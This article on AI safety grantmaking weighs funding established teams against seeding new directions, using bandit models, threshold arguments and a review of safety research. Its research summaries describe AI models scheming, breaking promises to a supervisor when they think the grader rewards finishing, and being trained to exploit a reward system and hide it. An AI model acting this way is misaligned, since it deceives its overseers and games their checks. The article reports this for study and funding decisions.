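They acknowledge that clumsy attempts to influence AI companies could backfire, and that slowing the more cautious companies could let a less cautious one build AGI first. Larsen considers this the strongest argument against their proposal. It applies mainly to measures that slow only some developers, and much less to an industry-wide slowdown. An industry-wide slowdown would give funders the same extra rounds of learning but is harder to bring about.

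## The case for scaling existing work, and what counts as proven

Unless someone delays the deadline, a funder with only two or three rounds left also has practical reasons to prefer existing teams. These reasons don't depend on the bandit model, and people who run safety organisations or make grants have argued for them in some detail.

### Why existing teams have an advantage

New talent "needs time to get its bearings before doing useful direct work", according to *We need unhobbled donors*. Suppose a funder takes six months to find a founder, whose new team then builds up steadily to full output over a year. An established team with the same money builds up to the same extra output over six months. With ten years left, the new team has to be 8 per cent more productive per year to make up for its slower start. With three years left it has to be 38 per cent more productive, with two years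 75 per cent, and with one year six times as productive.

A safety method also has to reach the people who would use it, mainly AI developers and governments. Marius Hobbhahn, in *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), asked what to advise a company that expected to build AGI by 2027 and would accept a delay of at most three months. For planning purposes, he assumed that two or three years would bring no major scientific breakthroughs in safety and no major treaties: "We roughly have ++ versions of the tools we currently have". This assumption, which he called conservative, suits a plan that has to work even if research goes badly, but it isn't evidence that new research would fail.

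Established groups may also have access that newcomers lack. Apollo Research, where Hobbhahn works, tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. In 2026 it worked with OpenAI on an experiment using unreleased versions of one of the company's models. A team in its first year would probably struggle to arrange that.

In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview from July 2025, Karnofsky, who set out the case for hits-based giving in 2016, listed 39 projects he would like to see, most of them concrete and well defined. He said safety work used to give people little feedback, but now "if you're trying to solve a problem, you'll know if you solved it". Karnofsky works at Anthropic, which his wife co-founded, so he has a financial interest in the company. If he is right, a funder can pay for useful work without waiting for a new idea. But clear feedback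 also makes new ideas cheaper and quicker to test, so his point is a stronger reason to fund well-defined projects over vague ones than to fund old directions over new ones.

Speculative grants also take up a lot of grantmakers' time. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving says that creating new grantees takes "far more staff capacity per dollar moved" than renewing old grants or answering proposals. Suppose a grantmaker has time for 20 renewals a year at $2 million each, and that setting up a new organisation takes four times as long and uses half as much money. The grantmaker can give $40 million to existing teams or $5 million to five new ones. If the other $35 million would sit unspent, the new organisations have to do eight times as much good per dollar to match the renewals. Muehlhauser's team has moved towards creating new grantees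 anyway, so it presumably expects the best of them to be worth the time.

Established teams can often use more money right away. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post said that Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell could each absorb another $10 million. Some of this spending doesn't require hiring. Coefficient Giving encourages grantees to consider larger computing budgets, and higher salaries to compete for talented people. Other work requires more staff. METR has about 30 potentially valuable projects but only enough people to take on one or two a quarter, so doing them all would take roughly four to eight years.

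How fast existing teams can grow is therefore the main limit on this argument. In an earlier post, *There should be more AI safety orgs*, Hobbhahn wrote that a handful of existing organisations could make the field ten times larger in about four years, which means growing by 78 per cent a year. Doing it in two years would mean more than tripling in size each year, which he thought would probably take additional organisations. He wanted the faster growth because he expected AGI fairly soon, so short timelines were for him a reason to found new organisations. *Philanthropy needs ambitious projects immediately* reaches a similar conclusion on the grounds that donors are expected to bring orders of magnitude more money than the field's good organisations could absorb. Neither argument is strictly about exploration, because a new organisation can still work on an old direction.

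### Three meanings of "proven"

These advantages matter only if the work is worth expanding. In the bandit model, the player has observed the proven option's success rate, which stays the same until the end of the game and applies equally to every further use. For a safety method, the three corresponding claims are that it works on today's models, that it will work on much stronger ones, and that more money will buy more of it.

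People tend to call a method proven based on the first claim alone. Suppose a method succeeds in 80 per cent of tests on current models, and has a 60 per cent chance of working equally well on the models that matter and a 40 per cent chance of not working on them at all. Its expected success rate on those models is 48 per cent, slightly worse than the 50 per cent for the unknown option in the earlier examples. The same doubt applies to a new method designed for current models, so the comparison shifts towards the new direction only if its researchers have designed it with stronger models in mind.

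Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*, which invited grant applications in 2025, warned that many techniques that might make early transformative AI safe "seem likely to break down" as AI advances. Most of them rely on the AI being unable to outsmart people completely and not pursuing goals far beyond its immediate task. The call also set a higher bar for new organisations and for entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. These positions are compatible if the established methods only have to work for a while. Hobbhahn's plan, for instance, needs them to work on the first AI that greatly speeds up research, but not on every later AI. Funders who call a method proven should therefore be able to say how strong a model they think it works on.

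### Alignment training

Alignment training is further training that aims to make a model behave as its developers intend. It is probably the most established direction in AI safety. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates that more than 500 people work on it full time, and most of the industry funds it.

Some evidence suggests that existing safety methods work on current models. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes joint work with Apollo Research on scheming, which means pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing other aims. The researchers found behaviour consistent with scheming in controlled tests of several companies' leading models, and developed an early training method that reduced it.

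Whether such training will keep working depends partly on how companies build their next models. Companies increasingly use reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's attempts at a task and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do what its developers want or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which of the two it has learned.

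Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other on documents with these preferences swapped. Each copy then went through about 300 trials in which it promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool but couldn't finish its task without that tool.

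| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it thought the grader wanted. A similar trend appeared on 14 coding tests, where the preferences were about harmless style choices such as which quotation marks to use. On average, the grader's influence grew during training, while the relative influence of users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law changed comparatively little.

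They also tested the method on another model, gpt-oss-120b, before and after training that taught it to cheat on its tasks. The difference in the grader's favour rose from 33 points to 86. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same team, reports that a second model with similar training changed much less, consistent with its makers' view that it had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

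This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model give more weight to its grader, but it comes mainly from a single training run. The versions of o3 had no safety training, so the results don't show how the released model behaves. The trend was stronger on some tests than on others. Both sets of documents made the earlier version break fewer promises, perhaps because reading so much about honesty had its own effect.

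The result gives funders less reason to rely on past success. If a model behaves well because it expects a grader to reward good behaviour, a high score on a safety test is weaker evidence of how it will behave when nobody is grading it. Alignment training may then teach the model which behaviour earns rewards in certain situations without changing what it is trying to do. Højmark and colleagues cite preliminary support for this from earlier work by Apollo and OpenAI, where the effects of alignment training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders during training. The same method could therefore become less effective from one generation of models to the next.

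More money from philanthropists would also buy little extra alignment training. If a foundation paid for 20 more researchers, it would add at most 4 per cent to a workforce of 500, and companies might have hired them anyway. Philanthropic money would add more to independent tests of whether the training works, because companies have less reason to pay for those.

### Interpretability and auditing

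Interpretability research tries to understand what happens inside a model instead of judging it only by its behaviour. It has many researchers and publications, but its practical record in 2025 was weak. According to Open Philanthropy's call, real-world applications had been limited, and researchers had found few cases in which these methods outperformed methods that look only at behaviour. The most widely studied approach used sparse autoencoders, tools that split a model's internal activity into parts that people may be able to understand. Arb Research lists a 2025 report in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team described negative results for these tools on practical tasks and gave the research lower priority. A funder that judged interpretability by its number of researchers would have thought it well established.

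There has been some progress since. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic, while training Claude Opus 4.8, used a monitor that reads the model's internal activity. It detected awareness of the grader in about 5 per cent of the training episodes sampled. Interpretability might also stay useful for longer than methods that rely on behaviour, because it could still be informative when good behaviour in tests no longer is. That is a reason for hope, but nobody can yet test whether it holds for much stronger models.

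In alignment auditing, investigators look for hidden goals in a model before a company releases it. In 2025, Anthropic had four teams investigate a model its researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its reward system and to conceal that it was doing so. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) write that methods from this exercise informed later audits of production models, so auditing has already moved from research into practice. But the researchers knew the right answer because they had planted the goal themselves, and nobody would know it in advance for a stronger model that had developed its own goals.

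Auditing has the clearest case for more money. Sheshadri and colleagues released a copy of the practice model because they thought more public models like it would help progress. A funder can pay for each one separately, and other teams can then use it.

When there is uncertainty about an established method, a funder can also explore without seeding a new direction, by paying to test the method on each new generation of models. The results will show whether to keep scaling it. Open Philanthropy marked such stress tests as one of its favourite topics in its call. The experiment on o3 is similar because an established organisation used a new method to find out something that affects many older ones.

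### When the proven option's payoff changes

In the simplest bandit problem, what the player learns about an option stays true. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2019), in *Optimal Exploration–Exploitation in a Multi-armed Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, studied a game in which each option's average payoff lies between 0 and 1 and can change every round. For each pair of consecutive rounds, they took the largest change in any option's average, and they added these changes up over the whole game to get a total, *V*. They then compared the player with someone who always knows which option is best at the moment. With *K* options and *T* rounds, the lowest worst-case regret that any strategy can achieve is of the order of

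(*KV*)^(1/3) × *T*^(2/3).

When payoffs never change, the worst-case regret grows only with the square root of *T*. When payoffs can change, it grows as fast as for the doctors with only two batches of patients, even if the total amount of change stays fixed as the game gets longer. If the total change grows in proportion to the length of the game, so does the worst-case regret under any strategy.

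A player in such a game can never stop exploring, because an option that was worse last time may be better now. Besbes and colleagues add that a good strategy has to "forget" old results at a suitable rate. A safety funder should therefore give a method's success on models from three years ago less weight than its success on this year's models.

Their result applies to long games, but the same effect can appear over three rounds. In the earlier break-even table, a player with three rounds left should not explore if the proven option succeeds 60 per cent of the time. Suppose a new generation of models will lower this rate to 55 per cent after the present round, while the unknown option's rate stays the same. Trying the unknown option first then gives 1.725 expected successes, compared with 1.708 for the best plan that starts with the proven option, so the five-point fall is enough to make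 exploring first the better choice.

A much larger fall can reverse the result again. If the proven option's success rate will drop to 30 per cent, the player should use it now, while it still works, and then switch (1.60 expected successes against 1.52). An early trial is less useful here because the player will switch after this round whatever the trial shows. But with three or more untried options, the player should explore at once (1.71 against 1.68) to find out which one to switch to. A funder that expects its main direction to become obsolete is usually in this last situation, since it has more than one possible replacement.

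### When more money buys less

The model also assumes that using an option more doesn't make it less productive. If returns diminish, a funder should look at what the next grant would add (the marginal return), but a direction's record shows only its average return.

Suppose the team of ten researchers that could grow to thirty now produces ten useful results a year, and that its output grows with the square root of its size. With thirty researchers it would produce about 17.3, so the twenty new ones would add only about 0.37 each. If researchers in new teams are expected to produce 0.4 each, the new teams are the better choice, even though the established team's record of one result per researcher is two and a half times as good. This would hold even in the last round, because it doesn't depend on learning anything.

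The square root is only an assumption, and returns can also increase for a while, for example if a small team lacks the computing power for an important experiment. But grantmakers do find that returns diminish. When the commenter asked why five good organisations still had room for more money, Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups but gave some general reasons. One was that an organisation may be able to put more money to good use, but "not above our ROI [return on investment] bar on the current margin". His other reasons were unrelated to diminishing returns. Some organisations want money from other sources, and Coefficient Giving lacks the staff to review every grantee's needs as soon as they change.

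The marginal return also depends on what other funders will do. *We need unhobbled donors* acknowledges that organisations need years to build credibility, but argues that for small donors "Seeding matters more than scaling". It predicts that the largest funders will expand proven organisations anyway, so a small donor's money would mostly replace theirs. If so, a small donor and a large foundation with identical timelines should make different grants. The advice is weaker where the large funder is slow, because an organisation waiting six months for a renewal decision may gain a great deal from a small donor who can pay now.

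### When the same news changes both

The argument from short timelines assumes that they reduce the number of rounds but don't change the proven option's success rate. In practice, the same news can change both. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 were one reason many people at the start of 2025 expected transformative AI sooner. Companies trained these models with large amounts of reinforcement learning, the kind of training that made o3 more sensitive to its grader.

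Policy work faced a similar upheaval in the same months. Donald Trump's return to the presidency made the United States less likely to follow European regulation and left plans for a Democratic administration without their intended audience. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reproduced the approach behind o1 at a much lower cost. This weakened any strategy that relied on a long American lead, including the hope that the leading American companies could safely slow down near the end. Shorter timelines also hurt plans that needed five years or more, such as protecting AI models against theft by the most capable states. Many of these strategies had looked established a few months earlier. But public communication and demonstrations of dangerous behaviour came to look more valuable.

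One of the new conclusions was a forecast that companies would increasingly keep their best models to themselves, leaving outside researchers unable to contribute much. A critic disagreed, arguing that over the past year freely available models seemed to have moved closer to the best ones, and researchers inside the companies had mostly been in a worse position to do research than those outside. A funder that abandoned independent research because of the forecast would have been relying on a disputed guess.

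*AI safety landscape and strategic gap* claims that much current safety work is most useful if transformative AI is more than 15 years away. A funder who believes this and then adopts a five-year timeline can't simply scale what they already fund, because the shorter timeline makes that work less valuable and leaves less time to replace it.

The two effects can cancel out. Suppose a funder estimates that its proven direction succeeds 62 per cent of the time. With five rounds left, the break-even rate is 63.6 per cent, so the funder should try something new. If news then suggests only three rounds are left, the break-even rate falls to 59.1 per cent and the funder should scale the proven direction. But if the same news also lowers the funder's estimate to 57 per cent, the funder should still try something new.

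## High-variance bets when the likely outcome is bad

The comparisons so far count expected successes, so two successes are worth twice as much as one. That may be the wrong measure for a funder who expects AI to lead to catastrophe. If the field's present work is likely to fall well short of preventing one, a little more of it may not change the outcome. That funder may prefer a high-variance bet, a project with a wide range of possible results, including a small chance of a very large gain.

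This preference for high-variance bets does not depend on learning from them. A lottery ticket has a wide range of possible results but teaches its buyer nothing about the next one, while a cheap pilot can improve the next decision even if it has no chance of a large gain. A high-variance bet, like the long shots in hits-based giving, can therefore be the best grant even in the last round, provided it succeeds in time.

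Under hits-based giving, a funder accepts a long shot only when its expected value is at least as high as that of safer grants. If the funder's goal is to get past some threshold, a long shot can be the better choice even when its expected value is lower.

### When only a threshold counts

Suppose a funder can measure progress on safety in units. A safe project adds a normally distributed amount with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. A speculative project has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3. If every unit is worth the same, the safe project is twice as good. But suppose humanity avoids catastrophe only if the project's contribution reaches a certain threshold, and anything less makes no difference. The table shows each project's chance of reaching that threshold.

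| Threshold | Safe project | Speculative project |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 37% |
| 2.5 | 31% | 31% |
| 3 | 16% | 25% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 16% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 9.1% |
| 10 | about 0 | 0.1% |

The speculative project is better whenever the threshold is above 2.5. Its 37 per cent chance of making a negative contribution doesn't count against it, because missing the threshold by a lot is no worse than missing it by a little.

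A funder rarely knows where the threshold is. Suppose it could be either 1 or 5. The speculative project gains nine percentage points if the threshold is 5 but loses 34 if it is 1, so it is the better choice only if the funder is at least 79 per cent sure that the threshold is 5. A funder who thinks the problem is probably hard, but sees a one in three chance that it is fairly easy, should choose the safe project.

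The example also assumes that a single project decides the outcome, but many people work on AI safety, and nobody knows how much they will achieve. Suppose the funder expects the field to end up 5 units short without the new project, with a standard deviation of 10. The chance of success is then 38 per cent with the safe project and 35 per cent with the speculative one. The safe project is better whenever the standard deviation of the shortfall is above about 3. When the funder is this unsure how far the field will fall short, each extra unit of progress is about equally likely to be decisive, so a project's average contribution matters most.

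This weakens the threshold argument considerably for small grants. Even if survival is all or nothing, a funder can use the argument to justify a long shot with a low expected value only if it is fairly sure that the rest of the field will fail by a wide margin.

### Gamblers and hungry birds

The mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage analysed a similar choice in a 1965 book on gambling. Shepp (2009) describes their gambler as someone who must repay a debt in full or be killed by the mafia. The gambler has some money, but not enough, and can only get more by betting in a casino.

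Siegrist's *How to Gamble If You Must* explains the simplest version, called red and black. On each turn, the gambler bets any amount up to what they have, and either wins the same amount or loses the stake. They continue until they reach a target or have nothing left. Timid play means betting $1 each time, while bold play means betting everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. Dubins and Savage proved that no strategy beats bold play when the odds are against the gambler.

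At an American roulette table, a bet on red wins 18 times in 38. A gambler who has $50 and needs $100 has a 47 per cent chance of getting it with bold play, which here means staking all $50 on a single bet. With timid play, betting $1 at a time, the chance is 0.5 per cent. Timid play does worse because the gambler faces the casino's odds many times instead of once. By Siegrist's formulas, the timid gambler makes about 940 bets on average and loses about five cents on each, which adds up to nearly all of the $50.

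If the odds favour the gambler, timid play is better. With 20 chances in 38 of winning each bet, timid play reaches the target 99.5 per cent of the time and bold play only 53 per cent. A gambler who thinks the two sets of odds are equally likely has exactly a 50 per cent chance with either strategy, but could do better by starting with small bets and switching to large ones if the early results were bad. So learning can still help someone who cares only about reaching a threshold, if there is time for it.

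The analogy with grants is weaker than it looks, because a bold gambler makes bigger bets at the same odds as a timid one, while a funder who moves money from an established team to a strange new idea may be accepting much worse odds. Taken literally, bold play could just as well mean giving the whole budget to the best established grantee.

Limits on the size of a bet complicate the result too. In *Subfair red-and-black with a limit*, Heath, Pruitt and Sudderth (1972) studied a casino that caps each stake. If the cap is the target divided by a whole number, the gambler should still bet as much as possible. They showed that for many other caps, this is not necessarily the best strategy. Funders face caps as well, since a new team can absorb only so much money in a year.

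Biologists have applied the same reasoning to animals. Suppose a bird has to eat ten seeds by nightfall to survive until morning. One feeding place always provides eight seeds, and another provides 16 half the time and none otherwise. Both average eight seeds, but the bird will starve if it chooses the steady place and has an even chance of surviving if it gambles. If it needs only six seeds, it should choose the steady place, because it would survive there and risks starving if it gambles.

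Bateson (1997) calls this the daily energy budget rule and credits it to a 1981 paper by the biologist David Stephens. An animal should avoid risk when the steady option is enough to get it through the night, and seek risk when it isn't. In *Energy Budgets, Risk and Foraging Preferences in Dark-Eyed Juncos (Junco hyemalis)*, Caraco (1981) offered captive birds a constant reward and a variable one with the same average. Birds that were gaining energy faster than they needed preferred the constant reward. *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* describes an earlier experiment with a related species, the yellow-eyed junco, in which hungry birds preferred the variable reward.

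Later evidence is mixed. In *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*, rats avoided risky feeding patches when other food was quick to reach. In poorer environments, where other food took longer to reach, they spent equal time in risky and standard patches, so they had become more tolerant of risk but didn't seek it. The arithmetic behind the rule doesn't depend on whether animals follow it.

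According to *Irrational risk aversion in an ant*, recent theoretical work finds that an animal with a very low energy budget should become indifferent to risk again. If the bird needs 20 seeds, even the lucky result of 16 won't save it. The table of thresholds shows the same pattern, with the speculative project's advantage falling from about 14 percentage points at a threshold of 4 to nine at 5 and almost nothing at 10. Extreme pessimism is therefore a poor reason for taking risks, because a funder who thinks no available project could be enough gains nothing from a wider spread of results.

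### Should funders back stranger projects?

In 2026 some people in AI safety argued that funders should give some of their money to projects that most funders would consider strange. Their suggestions include human intelligence amplification (making people more intelligent so they can solve the problem) and relocating AI company whistleblowers and protecting them physically. Others have proposed buying up scarce parts of the supply chain for AI chips, or working through churches, which already have members, local standing and experienced lobbyists.

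The argument assumes that extinction is the default outcome and that most current safety work won't prevent it. Even a very successful project to test AI models for dangerous abilities might change little, whereas successful intelligence amplification might change a great deal. The argument also assumes that if humanity is going to die out anyway, a project that fails badly is about as harmful as one that fails quietly, and that strange projects have a wider range of results than ordinary ones. If all this is right, strange projects are more likely than ordinary ones to prevent extinction, even if nearly all of them turn out to be useless.

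Supporters of this view also think that funders have ignored such projects because they don't seem normal, rather than weighing and rejecting them. They point out that funders were slow to take very short timelines seriously, then AI governance, and then activism for a pause in AI development. This history shows that funders sometimes overlook good options. Estimating how often they do would also require counting the unusual ideas they ignored that came to nothing.

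The first premise matters most, and a high probability of catastrophe is not enough to establish it. Someone can put the chance of catastrophe at 95 per cent for two different reasons. They may be sure the world is dangerous and think only a surprising event, with perhaps a one in 20 chance of happening, could save it. Or they may be unsure how dangerous the world is, and think there is a one in 20 chance that alignment is fairly easy or that regulation will come in time. In the first case, humanity's survival depends partly on unusual action. In the second, humanity survives if things go normally, and an unusual project could spoil one of the few good outcomes.

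The argument for high-variance bets is much stronger for funders who are nearly certain of disaster than for those who think it quite likely. Suppose a funder gives a 95 per cent chance to a dangerous world in which established work fails, and 5 per cent to a fairly safe one. A strange project that raises the chance of survival by one percentage point in the dangerous world is worth funding unless it lowers the chance by more than 19 points in the safe one. If the two worlds are equally likely, that limit falls to one point. Christiano's roughly even odds of a takeover are nearer to this second case.

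Damage to the field's reputation is an example of this kind of harm. In the safer world, humanity may survive because a government listens to safety researchers at a critical moment, and a scandal over a reckless project could make it stop listening. Supporters of strange projects reply that the field should be willing to risk its reputation because extinction is the default whether or not that reputation is good, but this is true only in the dangerous world. Much of the harm from a scandal would fall on other funders and grantees, so a funder that considers only its own reputation will underestimate it.

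Strange projects can also interfere with each other. Political campaigns often succeed by repeating one clear demand. If activists make ten different demands, companies and politicians who don't want to act can more easily ignore them or pick the one that requires the least change. This objection applies to attempts to pressure people, but hardly at all to technical research, where nine failed ideas don't usually make the tenth less likely to work.

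A strange project doesn't necessarily have high variance. If it has a one in a million chance of success and otherwise does nothing, its likely results are less varied than those of an ordinary research grant. A funder should ask what would have to happen for a project to prevent a catastrophe, and how likely that is, rather than judge the project by its strangeness.

The deadline also matters for intelligence amplification. A commenter on *Upgrading the AI Safety Community* was enthusiastic about enhancing adults, but thought that timelines were too short for methods that start with children or embryos. At a hazard rate of 10 per cent a year, a method that needs 20 years to produce working researchers has a 12 per cent chance of being ready in time. At 20 per cent a year, that falls to about 1 per cent. At that rate, a 20-year project with a one in ten chance of working would have about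 a one in 900 chance of working before the deadline. The people with the shortest timelines therefore have the least reason to fund such a project, even though they may be the most attracted to desperate measures. A drug that improved adults' reasoning within two years would be more likely to be ready in time, but no one knows how to make one.

### Bets that don't fail together

A funder's long shots, like the vaccine candidates in Operation Warp Speed, may all fail for the same reason. Ten projects that each have a 5 per cent chance of success produce half a success on average, whether or not their results are related. But the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40 per cent if the results are independent, and 5 per cent if all ten succeed or fail together.

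Most groups of projects are somewhere in between. Suppose ten projects all depend on one assumption about how AI systems work, and the assumption has a 25 per cent chance of being true. If it is true, each project has an independent 20 per cent chance of success, and if it is false, they all fail. Each project still has a 5 per cent chance overall, but the chance of at least one success is 22 per cent. Adding more projects that depend on the same assumption cannot raise it above 25 per cent. Splitting the ten into two groups of five that depend on separate assumptions raises it to 31 per cent.

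This makes the case for unfamiliar ideas stronger than their individual chances suggest. An eleventh project based on the same assumption as the first ten would add about half a percentage point to the chance of success. An unrelated project with a 0.7 per cent chance of working would add more. So if the costs are the same and one success is enough, a funder with ten similar projects should choose an unrelated project over another similar one, even if the unrelated project is seven times less likely to work.

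But one success may not be enough. The next table gives the chance of reaching different numbers of successes with the original ten projects.

| Successes required | Independent projects | Projects that succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 5% |
| 2 | 8.6% | 5% |
| 3 | 1.2% | 5% |

If safety requires three successes, projects that succeed or fail together are about four times as likely to provide them as independent projects. For example, a company might need a new training method, a way to check that it has worked, and a security system that can run alongside it. A funder might do better to support three projects that rely on the same assumptions about AI, since projects that rely on incompatible assumptions can't all work. Diversity is more valuable among alternatives than among parts of a single plan.

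According to a 2026 argument for spreading money very widely, the main danger when money is plentiful and timelines are short is leaving out whole kinds of useful work, rather than funding a few bad projects. On this view, funders should support unrelated approaches based on different ideas of what alignment is. Some researchers treat AI as a tool to control, so they work on monitoring and interpretability. Others hope to develop AI that cares about people, which suggests different training methods. Political reforms, such as citizens' assemblies, could help governments regulate AI better.

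Supporters of this broader approach believe that funders tend to reject ideas whose results are hard to specify in advance. They suggest giving small budgets to more regrantors, who distribute money on a donor's behalf, and reviewing each grant after 6 to 12 months. Reviewing grants this early suits a short horizon, but not projects that are slow to show results, such as political reform or new theories.

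Projects with different philosophies can still fail together, because they have the same deadline. Suppose ten otherwise unrelated projects all need five years, and there is an even chance that transformative AI arrives first. If each has a 10 per cent chance of working given enough time, each has a 5 per cent chance overall. The chance that at least one succeeds is 33 per cent, compared with 40 per cent if their outcomes were independent. A funder can reduce this shared risk by choosing projects that would finish at different times, even if they come from the same school of thought.

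### Why has nobody funded it?

AE Studio, a software company that partly funds its alignment research from its other business, began a programme in 2023 to find and pursue neglected approaches to alignment. Its original list of ten included studying how the human brain produces concern for others and using brain activity as a training signal for AI. The company also planned to analyse a large collection of alignment research for gaps, and offered small prizes for outside suggestions.

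One approach that AE Studio has since developed is self-other overlap, an idea that few others were pursuing. Researchers train a model to represent itself and others in similar ways, hoping this will make it less inclined to deceive them. In 2024 AE Studio's researchers reported that this training greatly reduced deceptive answers from several language models in a simple test. The result is promising, but it doesn't show that the training would work on a much stronger model that had reasons to hide its deception, and a single result is little evidence of how often neglected ideas succeed.

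Other ideas on the list had problems that could explain why they were neglected. A critic worried that an AI trained on brain signals might learn to manipulate the signals instead of doing what people want. AE Studio agreed that the risk was serious, and one of its researchers acknowledged that some approaches are neglected for good reason.

*My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence* is more optimistic about neglected projects. It describes how a regrantor chooses grants, most of them below $50,000. The regrantor expects superintelligence to be catastrophic unless alignment theory advances well beyond its current level, and therefore looks for theoretical work that might apply even to superintelligence and avoids most interpretability and control research. In the regrantor's experience, projects that large funders have passed over are often good, and many of the best cheap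 opportunities go unfunded while large sums go to prestigious projects that are easier to explain.

A commenter replied that a funder who looks for neglected projects and ignores other funders' opinions will tend to be disappointed, because neglect is evidence that other people saw problems the funder has missed. But a funder who defers too much will count the same opinion several times and repeat other people's mistakes. The commenter thought funders just have to work out how much to defer.

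Earlier rejections can change whether an unusual proposal is worth funding. Suppose that one in 50 such proposals would succeed, and that a competent funder rejects half of those that would succeed and 90 per cent of those that wouldn't. A proposal nobody has reviewed has a 2 per cent chance of success. That falls to 1.1 per cent after one rejection and 0.35 per cent after three independent rejections. In the earlier example, an unrelated project needed a 0.7 per cent chance to beat an eleventh project of a familiar kind, so the proposal would still be the better choice after one rejection, but not after three.

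But if the three funders all relied on the same adviser, their rejections should count as little more than one rejection. And if they turned the proposal down because it was too small for them or might embarrass them, the rejections may have nothing to do with its chance of success. A funder can learn a good deal by asking the others why they said no.

Funders may have no one who can judge an ambitious proposal. Braun wrote in *Dan Braun's Shortform* (May 2026) that he wished the typical AI safety researcher were more ambitious, and that jobs and funding favour less ambitious work. He thought funders find ambitious proposals very hard to evaluate because such proposals usually lack good short-term milestones. One participant in the discussion guessed that only a few dozen people could evaluate them seriously, and that many of those people had strong opinions and favourite directions.

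Others doubted that the field needed more ambition. Buck Shlegeris, who leads the safety organisation Redwood Research, said that people on the forum LessWrong were too enthusiastic and credulous about novel, ambitious directions. He was glad that some people had tried such work, but thought that mechanistic interpretability had probably been bad for the field because its researchers could have done more useful work instead. Richard Ngo, another researcher, argued that trying to be ambitious often makes research worse, because people avoid interesting questions when they can't yet see how the answers would scale.

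Some ambitious work already has funding. Max Nadeau of Coefficient Giving said in the same discussion that he could quickly think of about $40 million in grants from the past year for mathematical research aimed at stronger guarantees of safety. Braun agreed that all the directions he had in mind had some funding, but he expected that researchers pursuing them could earn far more, perhaps ten times as much, doing less ambitious safety work at an AI company. If so, a direction may be neglected because few good researchers are willing to work on it at the salaries on offer. A funder could then help more by paying them better than by looking for a new idea.

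## What changes if AI systems do much of the research

A shortage of researchers willing to pursue neglected directions would matter less if AI systems could do part of the work. Many people expect transformative AI soon because AI is getting better at research and software tasks, and the same improvement changes what a grant can buy. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, might make experiments fast and cheap enough to run more rounds each year. They might also finish research that people have only begun. Either would strengthen the case for seeding new directions, but much more for some kinds of problems than others.

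### What automated researchers have done so far

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten known alignment failures in small open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each failure already had public benchmarks (standard tests that produce a score).

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Model |
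|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's false belief | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request in disguise | Phi-4-mini |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it processes | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for an unnecessary advantage | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false when under pressure | Gemma-2-2B |
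| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape its answer | Olmo-3-7B |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | Phi-4-mini |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Olmo-3-7B |

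Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip, received a score and tried again. The agents could see each other's results but never the test questions, and the scoring disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. For every failure, the model trained with the top method also beat the original model on another benchmark that the agents didn't know about.

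Twenty-eight people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea for the same benchmarks. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat it. On three of the seven, no human idea improved the model on every benchmark while leaving its general abilities intact.

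This comparison gave the agents an advantage, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. Even if 150 methods were all equally good, the highest score would be more than two and a half standard deviations above the average because of random noise. The human researchers may also not have been the strongest in the field.

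The difference in cost is harder to explain away. An agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting the chips used for training, while a researcher cost $150 an hour. Running five agents for 48 hours cost at most $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight-hour day.

If pilots become cheaper, it can be worth running more of them even with a nearer deadline. In the earlier pilot example, the proven direction succeeds 70 per cent of the time, the funder can later support 100 projects, and a pilot costs as much as two successful projects are worth, so the best number of pilots is four. If AI cuts the cost of a pilot by three quarters, the best number rises to 13. If a nearer deadline also halves the number of later projects to 50, the best number falls to eight, still twice the original four. But the example assumes that a pilot reveals exactly how good a direction is, which is realistic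 only where success is easy to measure.

### Why faster experiments may not add rounds

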